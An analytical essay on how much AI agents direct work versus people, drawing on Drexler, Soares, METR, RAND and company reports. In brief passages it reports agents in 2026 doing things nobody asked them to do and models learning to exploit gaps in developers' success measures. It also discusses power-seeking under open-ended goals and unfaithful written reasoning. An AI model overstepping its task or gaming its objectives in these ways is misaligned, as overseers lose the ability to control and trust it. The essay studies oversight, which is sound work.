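The 50% horizon is the wrong measure where mistakes are serious, as in a hospital or a bank, which would need horizons at much higher reliability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. It had too little data to measure 95% horizons with confidence. Ord calculates that if the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon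 of 80 hours would then have a 99% horizon of a little over an hour. If the failure rate instead falls as a task goes on, with a Weibull shape parameter (k) of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes. Ord regards these high-reliability estimates as deeply uncertain.

Human review before actions that are hard to undo gives people a more lasting role than checks at regular intervals. A company can let the agent run freely through work it can redo and stop it for review before a payment, a dismissal or an operation. These stops are few, so they cause little delay, and each one can prevent a large loss. The argument still depends on the reviewer catching mistakes that a cheaper automatic check would miss.

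Gwern accepts that three things may slow or stop the adoption of agents: fear of rare disasters, regulation, and the risk that many systems fail together, as when somebody hacks a whole fleet of drones. The essay adds that "the pressure will always be there". That is plausible, but pressure can last a long time without leading to adoption, and other people and institutions resist it.

### Who signs the contract?

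The economist Kevin Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, expects organisations to adopt agents much more slowly than the technology allows. He ranks five problems from easiest to hardest: explaining the task to the agent, making sure it tries to do the task, making sure it deals well with others, getting it the information and help it needs, and getting partners, customers and regulators to let it act.

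Bryan compares AI agents with the tractor. A farmer in 1885 might have foreseen driving to market in a motor car, but the larger gains came from tractors, which needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos, dealers and mechanics. Many farmers were still waiting for those benefits thirty years later. Likewise, an employee can try a chatbot on her own, but an agent that buys parts for a car maker needs information from people who may have reasons to withhold it. Workers may hide how much a new component would help them, and managers whose careers depend on the agent's choice will try to influence that choice.

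Bryan's most useful example for the human role is a 20,000-page contract that agents could negotiate, covering more contingencies than anyone could understand. He asks who will sign it, and whether a person who has to sign should be liable for something she can't fully read.

The answer would affect how much control she keeps. If she is liable, she has a strong reason to refuse to sign, or to insist on a contract short enough to understand. The agents would then have to write a less complete contract, and her company would lose some of the benefit of using them. If she isn't liable, her signature becomes a formality. Liability can therefore preserve real as well as formal authority, but only if the person who bears it is free to refuse. An employee whose boss expects forty signatures a day has little of that freedom, so for her, liability mostly means taking the blame.

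Bryan thinks these obstacles should be overcome. He wants companies to loosen their procedures and governments to create the legal arrangements that agents need, such as a reliable way to link each agent to an owner. He points out that society once developed new laws and careers for large corporations. If it does the same for agents, slow institutions will have given people time to decide which roles they want to keep, but no guarantee of keeping them. New companies may automate sooner because they have no old procedures to change.

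### Laws that keep a person involved

Legislators can reserve a role for people directly. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. But the article mostly requires oversight and leaves individual decisions to whoever uses the system, so one person who can intervene in a thousand loan decisions a day might satisfy it.

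The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, through a law that entered into force in July 2026. In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone.

Such laws change the economics because they bind competitors too. If every employer in a state has to involve a manager in dismissals, none can gain an advantage over the others by removing her. Employers elsewhere can still gain that advantage, which matters more for a software company than for a hairdresser. But a law can more easily require a manager to take part than to think about each case. A manager who approves fifty dismissals in ten minutes exercises formal authority over all of them but real authority over perhaps one or two.

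### RAND's two worlds

A country that kept AI in an assistive role throughout the economy would give up some growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much by comparing two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI agents can replace people entirely in both producing goods and doing research.

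In both worlds, output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and the number of human workers L:

- Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)
- Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Here α is 0.35, N is the number of AI agents, and ω, which ranges from 1 to 10, is the number of human workers each agent is worth. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware. It can grow faster starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, as computing becomes cheaper.

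Research improves A, though new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents join the research, and each counts as 1 to 20 people. Because most of these numbers are guesses, Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with different values.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
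|---|---|---|---|
| No new AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

On average, Agent World's annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher than Tool World's, but a few simulations with runaway growth raise the mean for 2045. An economy that grew at the median rate of 4.6% for twenty years would end up about 1.7 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%. Tool World does better in about 2% of the simulations, because agents in those simulations are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

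Growth rose sharply only in simulations where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, and the gains in the others were modest. If that is right, a country that lets agents do half its research will be under strong pressure to let them do the rest.

Sytsma also estimates that, to make up for the growth lost until 2045, the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. The report calls this threshold relatively modest, since preventing a catastrophe could easily be worth more. But starting the agents' rapid growth one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median case, which gives governments and companies a large incentive to hurry.

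These figures are meant as an upper bound on the benefits. The model assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or unrest. It also treats agents and people as perfect substitutes. If agents instead need people to work alongside them, as studies of current AI suggest, Agent World would grow more slowly. Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result is unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as an economy limited by the number of people.

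The model also has no variable for who sets the agents' goals. It estimates how much a country would lose by keeping people in all production and research, a much larger role than serving as the agents' principals. An economy could keep most of the extra growth if agents did the integration and people still decided what it was for. By the delay calculation, such an economy would fall noticeably behind Agent World only where people's decisions took up a large share of the time.

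## General models in the role of integrator

In 2019, Drexler could only outline the kind of machine that companies would need to automate integration. Large language models now match much of that outline. One model can read a request in ordinary words, split it into tasks, instruct other systems and judge what they return. The same model can also write a poem or explain a tax form, which most readers of the services model would not have expected.

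### One model for many tasks

Developers train a foundation model once, at great expense, on a broad collection of text and other data, and then adapt it to many uses. Often a typed instruction is enough. When it isn't, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task.

Drexler's 2019 report covered adapting an existing service to a nearby task, but not the possibility that one model might be close to almost every task. A reader could easily picture a separate model for each job, with automation spreading slowly from the cheapest jobs to the most expensive. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become, and points out that his report came out before GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

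When enough tasks share a model, it costs less than training a separate model for each. Suppose it costs 10 million to train a model from scratch for one task, while a foundation model costs 500 million, plus half a million to adapt it to each task. Separate models are cheaper for up to 52 tasks. For a thousand tasks, separate models cost 10 billion, while the foundation model and its adaptations cost 1 billion.

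Once a company has paid to build a foundation model, many tasks become cheap to automate at about the same time, so people may have less time to decide which roles they want to keep. Few companies can afford to build one, so thousands of services will depend on a handful of models. A fault in one of those models can appear in every service built on it.

Specialised models are still useful because large models cost more to run. A company that translates millions of documents will want the smallest model that translates well. The case for a small model is weaker in integration, because the subjects of the next request are unpredictable.

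None of this contradicts the definition of a service, since Drexler's translator already had broad knowledge and a narrow task. But in 2019 Drexler expected general ability to belong to the whole collection of services, and one component now has a large share of it.

### Generality as a specialty

Drexler argues that generality has itself become a specialised role. Large models interpret requests, keep track of context and reason at a high level, while smaller models provide specialised knowledge and do most of the work. He compares the large model to the prime contractor for an aircraft, which coordinates suppliers who know more than it does about engines or landing gear.

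He supports this by comparing the computing power needed to train models of different sizes. That power is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. To make the best use of it, developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters, so the computing power needed grows with the square of the model's size. Training one model of 500 billion parameters takes as much computing power as training 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion.

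The table works this out on the supposition that each model reads 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

| | 1 large model | 100 medium models | 10,000 small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in each | 500 billion | 50 billion | 5 billion |
| Tokens each one reads | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Total training cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total parameters | 500 billion | 5 trillion | 50 trillion |
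| Total tokens read | 10 trillion | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

Drexler emphasises the total number of parameters, which he treats as the collection's capacity to hold information. This total rises by a factor of 10 or 100 with no extra compute, but the amount of training text needed rises by the same factor. There may not be a trillion tokens about cardiology, and if the specialists are all trained on the same text to make up the shortfall, they will mostly learn the same things.

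Overlap reduces the gain in capacity too. Suppose 40 billion of each medium model's parameters go to grammar, arithmetic and other things every specialist needs. The hundred models then hold 1 trillion parameters' worth of specialist knowledge in total, plus the common part, which adds capacity only once because the other copies repeat it. Their combined useful capacity is about twice that of the large model, rather than ten times.

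The square law also depends on training each model on the amount of text that suits its size. A developer who wants a model that is cheap to run may train it on much more text. If every medium model is trained on the same 10 trillion tokens as the large one, each costs a tenth as much to train as the large one, and the budget covers 10 of them instead of 100.

Specialists are also cheaper to run. Drexler estimates that they cost 10 to 100 times less for the same amount of output. Many large models now narrow this gap by using only some of their parameters for each token, as the 2017 translation network did with its thousands of experts. Drexler says in a footnote that this saves a constant factor and leaves the square law in place. That is true, but the factor matters here because a model that uses a tenth of its 500 billion parameters for each token needs about as much computation per token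 as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

Another footnote acknowledges that fine-tuning avoids some of the costs of specialisation. Most specialists will probably be made this way, but a fine-tuned cardiology model is still a version of some developer's foundation model. The hundred specialists would then be an expense on top of the large model, and they would share its faults.

Drexler thinks specialist models were still rare in 2025 for two reasons other than computing costs. Cardiologists work in hospitals, while the people who know how to train models work in AI companies, which mostly develop abilities they can evaluate themselves, such as programming. Coordinating many models was also hard. He expects AI assistants to remove both obstacles by guiding experts such as cardiologists through training a model and by coordinating the models. His main survey of how far industry had already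 adopted orchestration is a footnote that one AI model wrote from another model's research report. He says he didn't check it and asks readers not to cite its details as facts. His example of an orchestrator is better evidence because its developers published what it did.

### An orchestrator at work

*Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator of the same name for biomedical research, in which a general language model chooses from tools, software and databases that people selected. An AI model first read the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 fields and listed the tasks, software and databases that the research had needed. The team narrowed the tasks to about 1,900 that came up often, reviewed those by hand, and ended with 150 specialised tools, each of which had to pass a test. They added 105 software packages and 59 databases.

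In one trial, a scientist wanted to switch off a human gene called B2M with the gene-editing system CRISPR. This requires a guide, a short sequence that leads the editing machinery to the right gene, and a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries the guide into cells. The scientist named the gene and the plasmid. Biomni then works roughly like this:

1. A separate language model picks the tools, data and software that look relevant, so that the main model needn't read about all of them. Drexler had imagined a search by distance for this step.
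2. The main model writes a numbered plan and revises it as it goes.
3. For each step it writes a short program, runs it and reads the output before deciding what to do next. Here it searched the plasmid for the place where the guide should go, and then used a design tool to produce three candidate guides.
4. It worked out which strands of DNA were needed, with ends that fit the cut plasmid, and wrote instructions for joining the pieces and growing the result in bacteria.
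5. It designed a way to check the finished plasmid by sequencing, and simulated the assembly to produce a map of what the scientist should get.

The scientist followed the instructions exactly. Bacterial colonies appeared the next day, and the two that the scientist sequenced both matched the design.

Biomni did all the integration, while the scientist chose the goal and tested the result in the laboratory. In a separate test of ten cloning tasks, reviewers who didn't know who had written each protocol judged Biomni's to be about as accurate and complete as those of a researcher with more than five years' experience. Biomni was also much faster than the researcher.

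Another researcher gave Biomni a vaguer job, supplying 458 files of glucose and skin-temperature readings from 30 people and asking whether they contained biologically meaningful patterns of body heat. Biomni treated a spike in glucose as a sign of a meal, chose how long before and after each meal to measure, and reported that temperature rose after eating by 2.19°C on average. The figure for individual people ranged from −0.11°C to 15.56°C. Eating doesn't warm skin by 15 degrees, so some of the readings presumably came from a change of room, a warm coat or a faulty sensor. The researcher had to notice this in a report that otherwise looked finished. The scientist studying the gene had specified the goal closely enough for an experiment to test the result, but in the temperature study Biomni also chose much of what the question meant.

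Huang and colleagues compared Biomni with other systems on eight kinds of research task, such as diagnosing a rare disease or finding a new use for a drug. Biomni's average relative improvement was 402.3% over the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 without tools, but only 43.0% over an agent that could call functions and run code but lacked Biomni's design. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from letting a general model write and run programs. A typical task took between 6 and 24 steps and used no more than four of the 150 specialised tools.

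Biomni still struggled with clinical judgment and with inventing new kinds of analysis, according to its developers. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of AI agents for examining tissue, adds that a system's ability to work across biomedicine doesn't show that it has depth in any one field. The review calls the combination of a general reasoning layer and specialist tools "a design hypothesis rather than a demonstrated optimum". Testing the hypothesis would require comparing such combinations with matched specialist systems.

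### Does dividing the work help?

An orchestrator that delegates to other AI models needs them to add something it couldn't do alone. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead model, Claude Opus 4, planned each research question and sent parts of it to copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, this system did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

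The gain required much more computing power. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. So dividing the work may help mainly because it is a convenient way to use more computing power. Anthropic says the design suits questions that split into independent parts better than it suits most programming, where the parts depend on one another.

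Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed the difference in computation by giving each arrangement the same limit on "thinking tokens", the text a model produces while working toward an answer. The questions required linking several facts, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a certain opera's composer. One model either answered alone, worked through a sequence of steps in separate calls, or argued both sides of a debate. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

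| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequence of agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models hardly reason. At every larger budget, the single agent has the best average, although debate nearly catches up and does better with the strongest model on the harder questions.

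Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that the agents pass to one another. If M is computed from C, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. For example, a summary can't contain more about the answer than the document it summarises. The theorem describes what a perfect reader could learn from C, but real models read long or messy material badly. When the experimenters replaced 30% of the tokens in the material with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the sequence of agents did clearly better.

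The theorem also doesn't cover agents that fetch new information. Anthropic's subagents brought back web pages that the lead model hadn't seen, so their messages weren't computed from what it already had. The two results are therefore compatible. Dividing the work helps when there is more material to gather than one model can read, but it mostly wastes effort when one competent model already has all the material.

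Two other comparisons support this. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same tools, prompts and computing power, and found that a badly matched form of coordination made performance worse. It also found that the benefits of multiple agents tend to shrink, or even reverse, as the underlying model gets better, a result Tran and Kiela cite. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use when several agents build applications together. Use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, because coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved.

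None of these experiments quite tests Drexler's prediction that a general model directing *specialists* will beat a general model alone. The agents in Tran and Kiela's study were one general model under different prompts, and Anthropic's were two general models. Biomni comes closer, but its specialised parts are mostly ordinary software. So there is good evidence that a general model benefits from tools and more computing power, but hardly any yet on whether it benefits from a hundred expert models.

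Whether one model or several agents do the work matters to people who want to direct it. When agents pass messages, a person or a monitoring system can see what has been done at each message and stop the work. They have fewer chances to do this when a single model does everything internally. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, the sequence of agents was about four percentage points less accurate than the single agent at budgets of 1,000 tokens or more, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a system can lose by using visible hand-offs. A hospital might gladly accept that loss, but a company competing on price probably wouldn't.

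### Soares's dilemma

If a general model does the integrating, the services model may no longer avoid the danger it was meant to avoid. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), the alignment researcher Soares replies to an "Imaginary Eric", who proposes splitting AI into separate services, each useful and none with goals of its own about the future. Soares expects that either the services will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and be irrelevant, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of alignment, which is getting a very capable system to aim at what people intend.

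He wrote this in July 2022 with editing help from Rob Bensinger, and warned that his imaginary opponents might misrepresent the real ones. It briefly states his expectations, with little argument. They rest on his view that at some point an AI system's abilities will suddenly start to work in many new areas, but the good behaviour people trained into it won't carry over in the same way, which he calls the sharp left turn. He also thinks that people who build systems without such divisions will get there before people using separate services can do anything to prevent it.

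davidad, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, quoted the dilemma in a discussion of his own plan for a safe open agency, and accepted part of it. In his plan, one component does contain enough general intelligence to worry about. It searches for engineering solutions, but it has to satisfy a formal specification of what may and may not happen, and other software checks its proposals against a model of the world. He didn't mind the charge that this goes around the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could safely defer forever. He wanted something that would work in the meantime. The plan relies on people being able to write the specification and build an accurate enough model of the world, which is a lot to ask.

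Another reply in the same discussion was that the services model never assumed limited intelligence. Drexler's argument about collusion concerns systems that may be superintelligent, and it relies on the conditions they work under. This answers the charge that services must be too stupid to be useful, but it does little to address a single component that is highly capable and in a position to direct the others, since that component doesn't need to collude.

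By 2025, Drexler had in effect accepted Soares's account of where the general intelligence would be. His orchestrators specialise in comprehension and high-level reasoning, which is at least close to the heart of intelligence. Without its language model, Biomni is just a collection of tools. Drexler and Soares still disagree about whether general intelligence in one component brings dangerous goals with it. The success of today's orchestrators at bounded tasks can't settle that, because both men would expect good behaviour now, Soares because the sharp left turn hasn't happened yet and Drexler because nobody has given the orchestrators an open-ended goal.

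As a further precaution, *Orchestrating Intelligence* suggests that developers could filter dangerous knowledge out of an orchestrator's training text and let it consult selected outside sources when a task requires them. An orchestrator has to know what to ask for, but it doesn't need to know everything itself. This precaution is sensible but limited, because Drexler also warns that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own. A laboratory that tested the orchestrator by itself could therefore find nothing alarming and learn little about what it could do with a hundred capable services.

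### Where control sits

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) examines which part of such a system controls it. A language model by itself produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the runtime, turns that text into actions. The runtime also holds the list of permitted tools, saves the memory, determines when to retry or stop, and gives the model the information it needs as text. The paper calls the boundary between model and runtime a Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division between mind and body, and compares three designs that place control differently.

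| | Bounded service | Cartesian agent | Integrated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What controls the process | People and institutions, with tight limits in software | The model and the runtime together | Mostly the model |
| Main advantage | Plans, checks and monitors without any lasting power to act | Improves quickly as developers add tools, and they can log and restrict what it does | Adapts better when conditions change during the work |
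| Main weakness | People may rely on bad advice | Small changes in the runtime can change its behaviour, and errors build up in long tasks | Hard to restrict or audit |

Biomni is a Cartesian agent by this account, since its model plans and writes code while a separate environment runs the code and returns the results. Drexler's model is broader than the bounded services category in which the paper places it. He counts a self-driving car as a service, though it acts on the world without waiting for anyone to approve each turn. His model has room for bounded services and for Cartesian agents with limited jobs, but least room for an integrated agent that keeps learning from its own actions.

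Separating the model from its runtime gives people a way to limit what the model can do. If the runtime doesn't offer a payment tool, the model can't pay anyone through it, however sound its reasoning. But the separation also makes systems harder to judge. A model may look weak only because its runtime works poorly with it, and a minor repair can then unlock abilities that nobody tested for. The written reasoning that passes between the two also isn't necessarily a faithful account of what produced the action.

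The paper predicts that control will move into the model unless people deliberately resist it. Developers increasingly train models on the outcomes of long tasks with tools, which teaches the model which tool to use, when to give up and what to remember. Rules that engineers once wrote into the runtime become tendencies of the model. Companies also sell the model and its runtime as one product, so customers may no longer see the boundary between them. The resulting systems work more smoothly, but they may also learn to exploit gaps in the developers' measure of success. If they do, limits in the runtime still restrict what they can do but no longer ensure that they are trying to do the right thing.

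In Anthropic's 2025 research system, an orchestrator model divided work among subagents, but people still told it how. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions or sent several to do the same search, so the developers wrote rules into the prompts: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. A model that has learned from experience how to divide work won't need these rules, but developers will no longer be able to change how it does so by editing a sentence.

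### When is an orchestrator an agent?

Nearly every orchestrator now meets Drexler's test of an agent, which is that it is best thought of as planning toward goals and interacting with the world. Written plans don't distinguish agents from open agencies either. Drexler proposed that an open agency makes its plans visible while an agent may hide them. But Biomni writes out its plans, and a reader of Drexler's essay replied that any general AI system people are likely to deploy will do the same.

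A more useful way to decide is to change one thing about Biomni at a time. As it stands, Biomni has a narrow goal for each request, stops when it delivers the result, and can act only by running code, while a scientist does the laboratory work. It is an agent by Drexler's test and a service by his definition. A system can be both, as we saw with the car.

Suppose first that the model runs indefinitely, checking each night's new data and reporting anything unusual about B2M. Running for years isn't dangerous in itself if a system has a narrow goal and little power, as a thermostat does, but it does affect who directs the work. When a task ends, the scientist has to decide whether to ask for another, whereas a task with no end continues until she remembers to stop it.

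Now suppose the model has a budget and a robotic laboratory. It still stops after every task, but it can order DNA and grow bacteria before anybody has read the plan. The harm a mistake can do depends more on this power to act than on how clever the model is or how long it runs. People can limit that power from outside the model, with a spending cap or a list of permitted orders.

Finally, suppose the scientist asks the machine to improve the treatment of immune diseases and leaves the rest to it. Of the three changes, this one moves the most decisions from her to the machine. It would have to choose which diseases and patients come first and how much risk is acceptable. The other two changes would also help it pursue this goal, so the usual argument about power-seeking, which was not supposed to apply to bounded tasks, applies again.

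The scope of the goal matters most to whether an orchestrator is still the kind of service that seemed safe, while persistence and power determine how much harm a badly chosen goal can do. Even a broad goal needn't turn the orchestrator into an open-ended agent if the scientist breaks it into steps. She can ask for a list of promising diseases, choose one, ask for three possible experiments, and so on. This is slower, and she has to do some of the integration herself.

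A bound's reliability also depends on what enforces it. A runtime that ends every task after five hours will do so regardless of what the model has learned, but if the model ends the task because it was trained to, the bound is only as reliable as the training. Either way, users see a system that finishes its work and stops.

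## Who directs the agents in use from 2024 to 2026

By late 2026, AI agents were doing much of the integration in software development and AI research, while people still chose most of the goals. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the agents, and it is stronger on who writes the code than on who decides what to build. People also kept the power to stop the work and used it several times in 2026, usually after agents had done something nobody had asked them to do.

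### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that agents can do the integrator's job. METR estimates them by timing skilled people on tasks and running models on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated the 50% horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

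The time horizon kept rising quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of that year, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which still leaves Opus 4.5 above four hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's later figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it has, so nobody knows how far above that the model's horizon was.

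In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. A company deciding how long to let an agent work unsupervised therefore has less guidance for the newest models than it had for older ones.

A long time horizon shows that an agent can plan a job, use tools, notice some of its own mistakes and put the pieces together. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks, each with a set goal and a way to tell success from failure, so the agent doesn't have to find out what someone wants, as a kitchen contractor does with a homeowner. The tests also measure what an agent can do alone, and people may let it do much less, or more, than that.

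### One engineer and half a million lines

Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner started writing it in 2021 in a programming language called Zig. By 2026 it had stability problems, and another language, Rust, offered guarantees against some of them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his reasoning about whether to switch. He thought a small team would need a full year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. He couldn't accept a year without improvements for users, so he had settled on stricter coding rules for the Zig version, although he disliked that plan. Then he decided to spend a week testing whether a new AI model could do the rewrite.

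Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He discussed the port with the model for about three hours before it wrote any code. The port then ran as about 50 workflows, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. New versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, included the Rust port from 17 June. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed", apart from startup being 10% faster on Linux.

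Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any official release at the time. This supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping the port, but it doesn't show how many faults the port contains or how many of the model's mistakes Sumner caught. Sumner also has an interest in the result, because Anthropic, which makes Fable, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

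Sumner chose the goal and handled the top layer of the integration by deciding how the work would go before it started. The model did most of what a team of engineers would have spent the year on. The task suited the model unusually well because, unlike the design of a new product, it started from an old program that already defined what the new one should do. If the two programs behave differently, something is probably wrong, and no one has to ask Sumner what he wanted.

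The port also shows that reducing the work of integration can give a principal more to decide, although discussions of automation tend to focus on the decisions people lose. Sumner had ruled out a rewrite because it would take too much of engineers' time. Once it took less, he could choose the rewrite he preferred.

### Anthropic's automation index

One project can't show how common this arrangement is. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the top three levels are the most relevant here.

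| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely | About 64% or more |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, starting from a high-level prompt | Write the prompt and supervise | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what to do, builds, tests and deploys | Nothing | None |

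The figure for AL3 comes from subtracting the 26% from the "more than 90%" that Anthropic reports for the two levels together. Between AL3 and AL4, people hand over most of the integration. They hand over the choice of goal and the acceptance of the result only at AL5, and Anthropic reports no work at that level.

The share at AL4 was under 1% in February, so on this measure a quarter of the integration moved from people to models in six months. The rise may overstate the underlying change. If a model that can do 70% of a typical task without help counts as a collaborator, and one that can do 80% counts as the leader, a modest improvement would move many tasks from one category to the other at once.

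Anthropic also rated itself, using its own models and internal records that included Slack messages. Those models may rate a task as AI-led when the decisive suggestion came from an unrecorded conversation in a corridor. The index also counts work without showing how much each piece mattered, so an engineer who spends a morning choosing what the next model should learn may account for little of the recorded work despite having a large effect on the outcome.

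Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing a stock-market filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer's daily volume of code was more than 45 times its 2024 level. The filing also describes engineers spending more of their time directing and reviewing AI work, which fits the index. But the volume of code is weak evidence of who made the decisions in it, because a one-sentence instruction from an engineer can produce a thousand lines.

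### An outside look at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from inside. Its findings, published in November 2026, suggest less autonomy than the index does, but a greater increase in speed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would "play a larger role soon".

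Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the company's version of a common capability index. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If a laboratory makes two years of progress in one, its leaders have to set priorities about twice as often, or for twice as much work at a time.

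Employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure warrants caution because METR collected it through informal Slack polls and interviews, a kind of evidence it had already criticised. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are badly calibrated when they answer such questions.

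Readers can't check much of the rest either. METR's evaluators explain in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions freely. They add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

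Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He also summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That may be the most useful statement published about Anthropic that autumn on who directs the work, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

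### Who chooses the research

OpenAI made the most explicit claim about who sets the goals. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company, people still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

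OpenAI was describing itself here, when it had good reason to reassure the public, but it also published some data that bear on the claim. It sorted the text its coding agents produced into six kinds of research work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

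That is weak evidence, because a decision can be stated in a few words. "Drop the vision project and work on reliability" is eight words, and the programming that follows may take millions. Agents could therefore have a large influence on priorities while writing little about them. The data do suggest that researchers weren't routinely asking agents for long strategic plans.

OpenAI also found that, over the six months it examined, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

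The count of interventions doesn't distinguish corrections from added information or changes of mind. If researchers mostly step in to correct mistakes, they will do so less as agents improve, for the same reason that checkpoints lose value as horizons grow. If they mostly step in because the first results changed what they wanted to know, better agents won't remove the need to step in, and may even produce those results sooner. The figure also rests on narrower evidence than it seems to, since a classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

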